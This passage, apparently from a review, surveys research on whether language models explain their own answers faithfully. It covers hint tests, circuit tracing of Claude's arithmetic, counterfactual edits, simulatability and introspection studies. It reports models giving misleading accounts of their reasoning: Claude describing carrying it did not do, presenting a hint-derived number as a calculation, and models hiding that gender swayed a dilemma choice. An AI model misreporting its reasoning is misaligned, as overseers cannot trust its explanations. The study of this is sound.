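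The test also works only on models that fall for the hint. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) reports that the company had no usable test of whether its models' reasoning was faithful. Its best earlier tests, including those of Chen, Benton and colleagues, depended on subtle misbehavior that recent models no longer regularly showed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "vanishing signal problem".

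A year later, Dhoot and colleagues found that all 11 of their models still followed a simple metadata tag. Anthropic was describing its own models and tests, and a hint that no longer works on one model may still work on another. But if a model follows a hint on only 6 of 60 questions, researchers have just six explanations to judge. Those six come from the questions on which the model was easiest to mislead, and they may not be typical. If a model ignores the hint every time, it has shown good judgment, but its explanations remain untested.

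### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for causes inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. A single unit in such a network is hard to interpret because it usually contributes to many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a substitute model that was easier to interpret, with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognizable, such as a number that ends in 9. They could then trace which features had activated which others in producing an answer.

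For 36 + 59, they found two pathways working in parallel:

- **A rough estimate.** Some features registered a number near 36 and a number near 60. These activated another feature for a sum near 92.
- **An exact last digit.** Other features registered that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. These activated a feature for sums that end in 5, much as a person remembers that 6 + 9 is 15.

Together, the two pathways gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

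The researchers then asked Claude in a chat how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers also traced the chat version of the problem and found the same features as before. Claude was right that the 6 and the 9 had determined the last digit, but the trace showed no carrying, and Claude didn't mention the rough estimate.

LIME and SHAP could not have settled which way the model added 36 and 59, because they show which parts of the input mattered, not what the model did with them. Both would show that the answer depended on the digits of the two numbers, which is true of either way of adding.

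The tracing method relies on a substitute that doesn't reproduce the original model perfectly, so the researchers add correction terms that nobody can interpret. The traces also don't explain why the model draws on some earlier tokens more than others. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the traces capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

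A trace is therefore better evidence that the model uses the steps shown than that it uses no others. Experiments on the original model support the last-digit pathway. In a list of academic citations, the same feature for 6 + 9 helped the model predict that volume 36 of a journal had appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. No such experiment rules out a carrying step in the part that the substitute misses, although the rough estimate makes carrying unnecessary.

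In another case, researchers planted a hint and traced the model's computation. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer and got 4. The trace showed that the model divided 4 by 5 and then wrote the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written steps led to that answer instead. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, changing the hint did not change the result.

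This case also shows the difference between the two kinds of faithfulness. The final answer depended on the written cosine, so the reasoning was causally faithful. It was still misleading, because it presented a number derived from the hint as the result of a calculation.

### Whether a model can reach its own earlier computation

Claude's schoolbook explanation is the kind of reply that Sarkar thinks all language models give. The argument has three steps:

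1. A real explanation of an output has to draw on facts about the process that produced it, such as the model's parameters or its internal activity.
2. A model asked to explain itself simply runs again and predicts text that suits the request.
3. If facts about the first run are not available in the second, the explanation cannot reflect them, "accurately or otherwise".

Sarkar calls a model's explanation of its own output an "exoplanation" because it is outside the output it is supposed to explain. The argument still applies when a single prompt requests both the answer and the explanation.

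The third step depends on an "if" condition that is only partly true. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which compute internal values at every token. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at later tokens use the values from earlier ones. When Claude writes its explanation, the values it computed for "36+59" are still available. Some software stores them and some recomputes them, but recomputing gives essentially the same values because the text up to that point is the same.

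Lindsey and colleagues give a clear example of a model using such values. Claude was given the first line of a rhyme, ending in "grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing those features at the line break changed the rhyme, while changing them at other tokens had no effect. The plan influenced the text several words later, though the model never wrote the plan out. In other cases, the model also kept important information at line breaks and punctuation marks.

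So a model has some access to its earlier computation, but only for tokens that are still in the conversation. If a product discards the hidden reasoning before the user asks "why?", the values computed during that reasoning are also lost.

The first step is also too strict. Sarkar counts LIME and SHAP as explanations with a real connection to the model's workings, but both methods change the input and measure what happens, without reading the model's parameters or internal activity. If a self-explanation names "boring" and deleting "boring" changes the label, the explanation has identified a real cause, however the model generated the text.

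Sarkar is right that nothing guarantees that a model's explanation uses the information available to the model. The values behind the rough estimate were available to Claude, but it described carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add by whatever internal method training produced, and separately learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which describe the schoolbook method. Training by imitation rewards explanations that resemble what people write, whether or not they match the features that produced the sum.

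Neither fact is permanent. The training experiments by Cheah and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, which rewarded or taught accurate reports, had some success. Mayne and colleagues report signs that models already know some things about themselves that outside observers don't. Sarkar proposes that chatbots answer "why?" with a disclaimer that they cannot explain their own behavior. A more accurate disclaimer would be that the explanation may be right but nobody has checked it.

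## Asking a model what change would have altered its answer

A user can also ask a model what change to the input would have led it to a different answer. The model replies with an edited version of the input. To check whether the edit changes the answer, the user pastes this version into a new chat, where the original answer can't influence the model. The check takes one more query and doesn't require token probabilities, and the edited text is usually fluent, unlike a copy with words deleted.

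An edit is valid if it changes the answer as promised. It is minimal if no smaller edit would have done so. Suppose a model refuses loans to people with incomes below $40,000, and an applicant who earns $35,000 asks what would have changed the decision:

| The model's reply | Decision when the model runs again | Valid | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If you earned $80,000" | Approved | Yes | No |
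| "If you earned $36,000" | Refused | No | No |
| "If you earned $40,000" | Approved | Yes | Yes |

An applicant who believes the $80,000 reply may give up, although a raise of $5,000 would be enough. One who believes the $36,000 reply may reapply after a small raise and be refused again.

One query shows that the $36,000 reply is wrong. The $80,000 reply passes the same check, so the applicant has to try incomes in between to discover that it is higher than necessary. By halving the gap each time, the applicant can locate the threshold to within $1,000 in six queries, but has then found it without relying on the model's explanation. The number of queries grows quickly when the decision depends on several features.

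### Seven models and three small tables

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured both properties on problems small enough to search completely. The models had to predict:

- whether a person earned more than $50,000, from age and education (1,920 combinations)
- whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations)
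- whether a patient had heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations)

The researchers collected each model's prediction for every combination. They could then look up whether an edit would change the model's answer and find the smallest edit that would. The predictions didn't need to be correct, because the test compares a model's edits only with its own answers.

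They tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two open models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3. After each prediction, they told the model to revise the data so that its answer would be the opposite. In a separate continuation of the same chat, they asked for the smallest revision that would change its decision and explained how they would measure size.

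Their measure, Gower's distance, divides the change in each of the *p* features by that feature's full range and averages the results:

*d*(*z*, *z′*) = (1/*p*) · Σ |*z*ₖ − *z′*ₖ| / rangeₖ

The excess distance of a valid edit is how much farther it is from the original than the smallest edit that would have worked. If the loan model considered only income, on a scale from $0 to $100,000, the $80,000 reply would be 0.45 from the original. The $40,000 reply, the smallest edit that works, would be 0.05 from it, so the excess distance of the $80,000 reply would be 0.40.

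The table gives averages for the seven models:

| Task | Valid, any change allowed | Excess distance | Valid, smallest change requested | Excess distance | Exactly the smallest change, when requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When any change was allowed, nearly all the edits worked, but many were far larger than necessary. All of o3's edits worked, but when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of its replies gave the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. A user can learn from such a reply only that large houses cost more.

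When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most edits failed. Llama's validity on house prices fell from 100% to 10%. The highest validity was 67%, for Claude on the income task, and no model exceeded 41% on the other two tasks.

The low excess distances under this prompt are less impressive than they look because they cover only valid edits. A tiny edit is valid only if the original case was close to the threshold, so the average comes mostly from easy cases. The figures also don't show how far the invalid edits fell short. An answer of $39,000 would be a much better guess than $36,000, but both count as failures. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

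The trade-off persisted with Llama when they tried three other distance measures, 20 rewordings of each prompt, and random sampling instead of greedy generation.

### Why the small edits failed

Mayne and colleagues considered three possible causes. One was that a model's threshold might change with the wording of the question, leaving no fixed boundary to find. They reworded the income question in 50 ways, and 91.4% of Llama's invalid edits failed with every wording.

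Another possible explanation is that models can't calculate the distances. Given a house and four alternatives, the three models trained to reason at length picked the closest alternative at least 98% of the time, while the others did so 58% to 72% of the time. But the reasoning models weren't consistently better at producing small, valid edits, so poor arithmetic can't be the main cause of their difficulty.

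The remaining possibility is that the models didn't predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 samples of reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-based model. The model compared several edits and calculated their distances correctly, but it often described the decision boundary as belonging to another model that it couldn't examine. The reasoning never addressed whether an edit would change the model's own answer. When the researchers gave the model a six-step plan that required it to predict this, many of its predictions were wrong, and its validity on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

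The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation. This explanation is reasonable, but 30 samples from one model are weak evidence for it, and written reasoning can leave out part of what a model does. All seven models are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

### Larger models and film reviews

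A September 2026 study appears to give a more favorable answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models on film reviews and on whether a statement follows from a short description. Each model labeled a text, edited it as little as possible to get the opposite label, and then labeled the edited version. The table shows how often the label changed with the basic prompt:

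| Model | Parameters | Film reviews | Does the statement follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 92% | 95% |
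| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

Model size and success rate had a rank correlation of 0.87 across both tasks and three versions of the prompt. The success rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in size.

These models had instructions to make minimal changes, and the large ones still succeeded about 80% to 95% of the time. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested mostly failed under a similar instruction, but their task was harder. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million with the smallest change, a model has to know where its own threshold lies, whereas it can make a negative review positive just by writing praise. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." That is a large edit, closer to offering the applicant $80,000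 than $40,000. For film reviews, Madsen and colleagues had simply requested an edit that would make the sentiment positive or negative, without mentioning the model's own answer.

The two studies also measure minimality differently. Kalyvas and colleagues compare the edited text with the original:

closeness = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)

Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. By this measure, "$80,000" and "$40,000" are equally close to "$35,000", because each differs from it by two digits. Mayne and colleagues compare an edit with the smallest one that would have worked. Finding that smallest edit for a film review would require searching an enormous number of possible texts. Kalyvas and colleagues explicitly don't claim to have found the smallest edits. In their example, replacing only "dull" and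 "predictable" might have been enough.

The results therefore don't conflict. Both studies found that large models can usually change their own answers when they aren't required to stop just past the threshold. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters. In the newer study, most of the improvement came below that size, and Qwen's results barely changed between 32 and 72 billion. It remains unclear whether greater size helps a model locate a threshold.

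Some of the correlation may also reflect how well the smallest models classify rather than how well they explain. A model that gives nearly every review the same label won't change its answer, no matter how good the edit is. The smallest Llama model altered about half of each review on average, yet its label changed only 3% of the time.

Larger models also made more of their changes in passages that people had marked as evidence for the label. Kalyvas and colleagues tried to encourage this by having the models list the decisive words before editing them. The edits then matched the human markings better, but the researchers conclude that the edits also became less faithful. Their figures only partly support that conclusion. Averaged over all models and both tasks, the label changed 63% of the time when the model listed words first, compared with 65% when the original answer stayed in the conversation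 and 62% with the basic prompt.

### Sampling edits and keeping the ones that work

*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* had already shown that validity depends on the task. Its two larger models produced valid edits at least 94% of the time for film reviews, but validity ranged from 11% to 41% for food recalls, which had six possible labels. The models often found the right word but replaced it badly. Llama changed "salmonella" to "E. coli", which is also a biological hazard, and the Gemma models just put "salmonella" in bold. An invalid edit can still identify the word that mattered. The prompt had not named a target label, and the paper suggests that naming one would help.

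Randl and colleagues later proposed a more general remedy. They have the model write many candidate edits at a high temperature, a setting that raises the chance of less probable tokens. They then run the model on each candidate and keep those that change the answer. They also give a formula for estimating how many tries this will take.

A simple estimate of this kind assumes that every try has the same independent chance *p* of success. The number of tries *n* needed to get at least one valid edit with probability *c* is then:

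*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 41% of edits are valid, six tries give a 95% chance of at least one success. If only 11% are valid, it takes 26 tries, each with one query to write the edit and another to check it. These figures assume that tries are independent, which isn't fully true in practice. If a model keeps replacing one bacterium with another in a particular recall notice, further samples may fail in the same way, and an estimate based on the average success rate for other notices will be too optimistic.

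In tests on three classification tasks, this sampling procedure was on average 16 times faster than SHAP. SHAP scores every part of the input, while sampling produces one or more edits that change the model's answer. For someone who only wants to know what would have changed the answer, such an edit is also a more direct reply.

Sampling can also reduce overshooting if the user keeps the valid candidate closest to the original. If the loan model suggested $36,000, $45,000 and $80,000, the check would reject $36,000 and the applicant could take $45,000 as the best available answer, though it would still be $5,000 too high.

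*iFlip* (2026) has the model revise its edit over several rounds instead of drawing separate samples. Between rounds, the model gets three kinds of feedback: the classifier's confidence, the words with high attributions, and comments in ordinary language. This balanced validity and minimality better than three existing methods. Pointing the model to words with high attributions was one of the most important components, so combining an attribution method with a language model can help here.

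Like LIME and SHAP, the check is an external test, because its evidence comes from rerunning the model. A language model proposes the changes, which makes them better aimed than random deletions, but the check would work equally well on changes that a person or a different model wrote.

A model might still be better than others at proposing edits for itself if it had information about its own behavior that they lack. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested for such an advantage by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behavior and, separately, each other's. With the same training data, the other model predicted a model's behavior as well as the model itself did. The test covered only two small models, and earlier studies of planted hints disagree about whether such an advantage exists.

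### What a valid edit leaves out

A valid edit identifies one change that would have altered the answer, but other changes might have worked too. The loan model might approve the same applicant with an income of $35,000 if the applicant had less debt, but a reply about income wouldn't show this. When an edit changes several things at once, as in o3's enormous houses, it doesn't show which changes were necessary.

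An edit can also change the answer without changing the part of the input that produced it. The newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" to label messages as atheist. Adding enough words typical of the Christianity group could outweigh that clue and reverse the label. The edit would be valid, but it would leave "Posting" in the header, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the classifier judged messages by their religious content.

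## Whether a model's explanation helps predict what it does next

If a loan model explains a refusal by pointing to a low income, a reader will expect it to approve a similar applicant who earns more. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases, and they test whether it does. Mayne had earlier led the study showing that models are poor at finding their own decision thresholds, but this test produced the strongest evidence so far in favor of self-explanation. The test doesn't depend on misleading the model, so it still works when planted hints don't change the model's answers.

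### Predictions with and without the explanation

The tested model reads a case, such as a description of a patient, gives one of two answers and explains its choice. Another model, the predictor, is given the case, the answer and a similar case, which usually differs in one or two features. It predicts the tested model's answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers check both predictions against the tested model's actual answer.

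They call their measure normalized simulatability gain. With *A* as the share of correct predictions, the formula is:

gain = (*A* with explanation − *A* without) / (1 − *A* without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third, because errors have fallen by a third. A gain of 1 means every prediction made with the explanations was right. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

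The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, three Claude 4.5 models and two Gemini 3 models, and averaged the results of five predictors. They used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six are tables of patients, employees, bank customers and the like, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Pairing existing records avoids the impossible cases that automatic editing can create, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

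| Tested model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

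Explanations helped for all 18 models. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest gain, and Gemma 3 4B, also a small model, had the highest, at 36.5%. Gains rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. Gemma 3 27B's explanations helped as much as GPT-5.2's, even though Gemma was right only 49.5% of the time on the six datasets with known answers.

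Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. That label may be too harsh in some cases, because the predictors might also have been wrong without the explanation. Still, even for the best models, a reader who relied on an explanation would have predicted the next answer wrongly about one time in five.

### Expecting too much change

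Part of the gain came from reducing how often the predictors wrongly predicted that the tested model would change its answer, a common error without an explanation. Among pairs where the answer stayed the same, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, made this error 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% of the time with one.

If the answer had stayed the same in 70% of all pairs (an invented figure), this correction alone would have raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 12 points. It gained only 10.9, so it would have become slightly worse at spotting real changes. The accuracy of always predicting the same answer would be a useful baseline, because that rule never makes this mistake.

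Explanations also helped better predictors less. They removed 34% of the errors made by the weakest predictor, Qwen3-32B, and 23% of those made by the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash. All 18 tested models and all five predictors are now well behind the best available, and a stronger predictor might benefit even less.

### Moral dilemmas and other hard cases

The average gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. All four Gemma models had negative gains on the dilemmas. The gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%, so its explanations increased the number of wrong predictions by almost a third.

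In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, but its explanation had not mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this dilemma. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part, though that is less likely given that both models switched in the same way.

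However, the misleading explanations did not generally seem to conceal social bias. In the income task, they were no more common when race, sex or age differed between the two cases, but they were more common when education differed. In the breast cancer task, they were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter to the task.

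Randomness explains only a small part of the remaining errors. The researchers ran Gemma 3 27B repeatedly to find its most common answer to each case. A predictor that always predicted this answer would have had a gain of 91.0%, compared with the actual 34.9%.

The main results cover only tasks with two possible answers, and most of the inputs are short descriptions made from tables. In a smaller test with written questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, close to the average for the moral dilemmas. A hospital could not assume that a good average on diabetes records would hold for its own notes, and an average cannot show whether the explanation of one patient's result is right.

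The test can also lead to a different conclusion than hint tests of the same models. Mayne and colleagues found that the gain generally rose in the open model family Olmo 3 during the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and reason. Dhoot and colleagues found that part of this training made Olmo 3 less likely to acknowledge a hint it had followed. These findings are compatible because a model can get better at describing how it uses ordinary features while leaving out an influence that reflects badly on its answer.

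### Explanations written by another model

A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if it revealed nothing about the tested model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They also excluded predictors from the family of whichever model had written the explanation. The table shows the average gains for the top three models in each family:

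| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, but other models' explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the gain. So most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply while knowing nothing about the tested model except its answer.

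In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 emphasized that she had been there less than three years, while Claude emphasized her low salary for someone of her age and education. The models then considered a second employee, who had a higher degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's second answer when they had that model's explanation of its first, but were wrong when they had the other model's explanation.

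Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that outsiders can't get from its inputs and outputs. Most of the models reason before they answer, so their explanations can repeat points from that reasoning, which the other models never saw. This could account for some of the difference without privileged access, but not all of it, because the Gemma models produce no such reasoning and still had an advantage. Their advantage was the smallest, and it fell to 0.8 points when the researchers included the weakest Gemma model. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also kept advantages of 3.4 and 8.9 points over each other's explanations.

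The result could still have causes other than introspection. The researchers randomized whether the explanation came before or after the answer, and an explanation that came first could influence the answer. A model that tends to write about how long people have been in a job will probably do so again in the second case, and answer accordingly. Its explanation would then predict its behavior because its habits are stable, even if it had never examined them. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that models may have learned facts about themselves during training.

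### Introspection experiments

The comparison follows a design by Binder and colleagues (2025). According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first one's behavior. The first model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the second model did. *Would this change your answer?* later found no such advantage with two small models.

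*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues interpreted these advantages differently. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues found no advantage beyond what this similarity would produce. In another of their tests, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models guessed their own temperature setting, which controls randomness, no better than they guessed other models' settings.

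The same objection applies to the difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points, because all the substitute explanations came from models in other families. If GPT-5 mini could explain GPT-5.2's answers as well as GPT-5.2 does, similarity between models in the same family could account for the difference.

Other experiments ask models about their internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two kinds. In one, the prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. Researchers measured how strongly the model internally represented each answer and sorted the results into three groups. The model then had to predict the group. In one version of the task, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Singh and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that saw only the basic numerical codes for two words,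 such as "France" and "Rome". It was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma, so success on this task doesn't require access to internal states.

In the other kind of test, researchers add a pattern for some concept to a model's internal values and ask the model whether it detects tampering. Anthropic's Claude models sometimes detect it. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the prompt's text pushed the model toward the concept. Four open models often reported this as tampering, even when instructed to distinguish the two. They may detect that something is unusual without identifying its source. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models because those models' internal values are not available outside Anthropic.

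### Attribution methods in the same contest

Mayne and colleagues write that self-knowledge gives models an advantage "that external explanation methods cannot replicate". Their experiment doesn't establish this for LIME or SHAP. It compared the models' own explanations with texts written by models that had seen one case and one answer, whereas LIME and SHAP run the tested model on many changed inputs. LIME's surrogate model is designed to predict the tested model's output for similar inputs. Each case had only 8 to 13 features, so a few hundred queries might have been enough for such a method to compete strongly with the models' own explanations.

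*Would this change your answer?* tested whether three other external tools, which describe a model's internal values in words, help predict the model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change another model's behavior. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. The tools did not improve Claude's predictions beyond what it could tell from the conversation. The paper excluded tools that change the input, as LIME and SHAP do, because using them could come close to running the experiment whose result Claude had to predict.

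Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, did compare self-explanations with an attribution method. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage, using 1,204 pairs of questions. Some explanations quoted the sentence or word that MExGen, in its SHAP-like version, had ranked highest. Others came from the model itself, either as a justification after the answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

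| Tested model | MExGen's top sentence | MExGen's top word | Justification after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.9 | −0.3 | 3.2 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9 | −1.1 | 2.8 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 22.3 |

The attribution method was 7 to 14 points better than asking the model "why?" after it answered. The models' earlier reasoning was better still. Single words didn't help, and when another model rewrote MExGen's evidence as a fluent sentence, the gain fell to about 2 points. The wording of an explanation can therefore matter as much as the method that produced it.

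Much of the benefit of the reasoning did not depend on which model was being predicted. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions about Llama and 18.2 on average to predictions about the other two. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The next question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, so any model that read the passage carefully would decline to answer.

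Reasoning traces also aren't always more useful than later explanations for predicting what a model does next. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user helped more than the reasoning traces, which were more than five times as long.

### Human readers

All these predictors were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no general-knowledge question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

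The gain in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, although Hong and Roth describe it as consistent. Sometimes an explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would judge police officers' work.

On the same questions, a language model's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, while random guesses would match about half the time. So the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured may not carry over to human readers, who could become more confident without getting better at predicting the model.

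### Whether the stated reasons are enough

An explanation can improve predictions and still leave out most of what determines the answer. Nguyen and colleagues test for this with a version of sufficiency that works on free text. As their conference slides set out, the test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about an input, such as a patient's record.
2. It explains the answer.
3. Given the explanation, it writes other inputs that could have the same explanation.
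4. It answers the question for these inputs, and the researchers compare the new answers with the original one.

If the answers vary, the explanation was not sufficient. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the result can depend on which inputs the model writes in step 3. Suppose a loan model approves people who earn over $40,000 unless they have large debts, and its explanation for an approval is "the income is above $40,000". That explanation is sufficient among applicants without debts, but not among applicants who often have large debts, because the model turns some of them down despite their income.

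Nguyen and colleagues found only weak links between sufficiency and a model's size or accuracy. The explanations were generally insufficient, but this is compatible with the positive results of Mayne and colleagues. In the loan example, a model's statement about income would help a predictor, though it would still be wrong about applicants with large debts.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested shorter explanations from newer models. Each model matched 100 invented clients with financial advisers and named the three most influential of 18 client features. The researchers altered each feature to see whether the recommendation changed (necessity), and hid the other 17 to see whether the recommendation stayed the same (sufficiency). They ran each test three times. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning.

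The order in which models listed their three features had an average correlation of about 0.35 with the measured effects, for both necessity and sufficiency. In about 58% of responses, a feature the model hadn't named scored higher than the weakest feature it had named. This is a demanding comparison, because the best of 15 unnamed features may score well by luck when each test has only three runs. In a second task, rating risky prompts, these omissions occurred less often, in 26% of responses for necessity and 9% for sufficiency. But each prompt contained only three or four risks, so a model that named three could leave out at most one.

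More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose its three features. In the adviser task, the share of responses that left out a more sufficient feature fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning level. The correlation between the order of the three features and their measured necessity rose from 0.19 without reasoning to 0.45 at the medium level, then fell to 0.35 at the highest.
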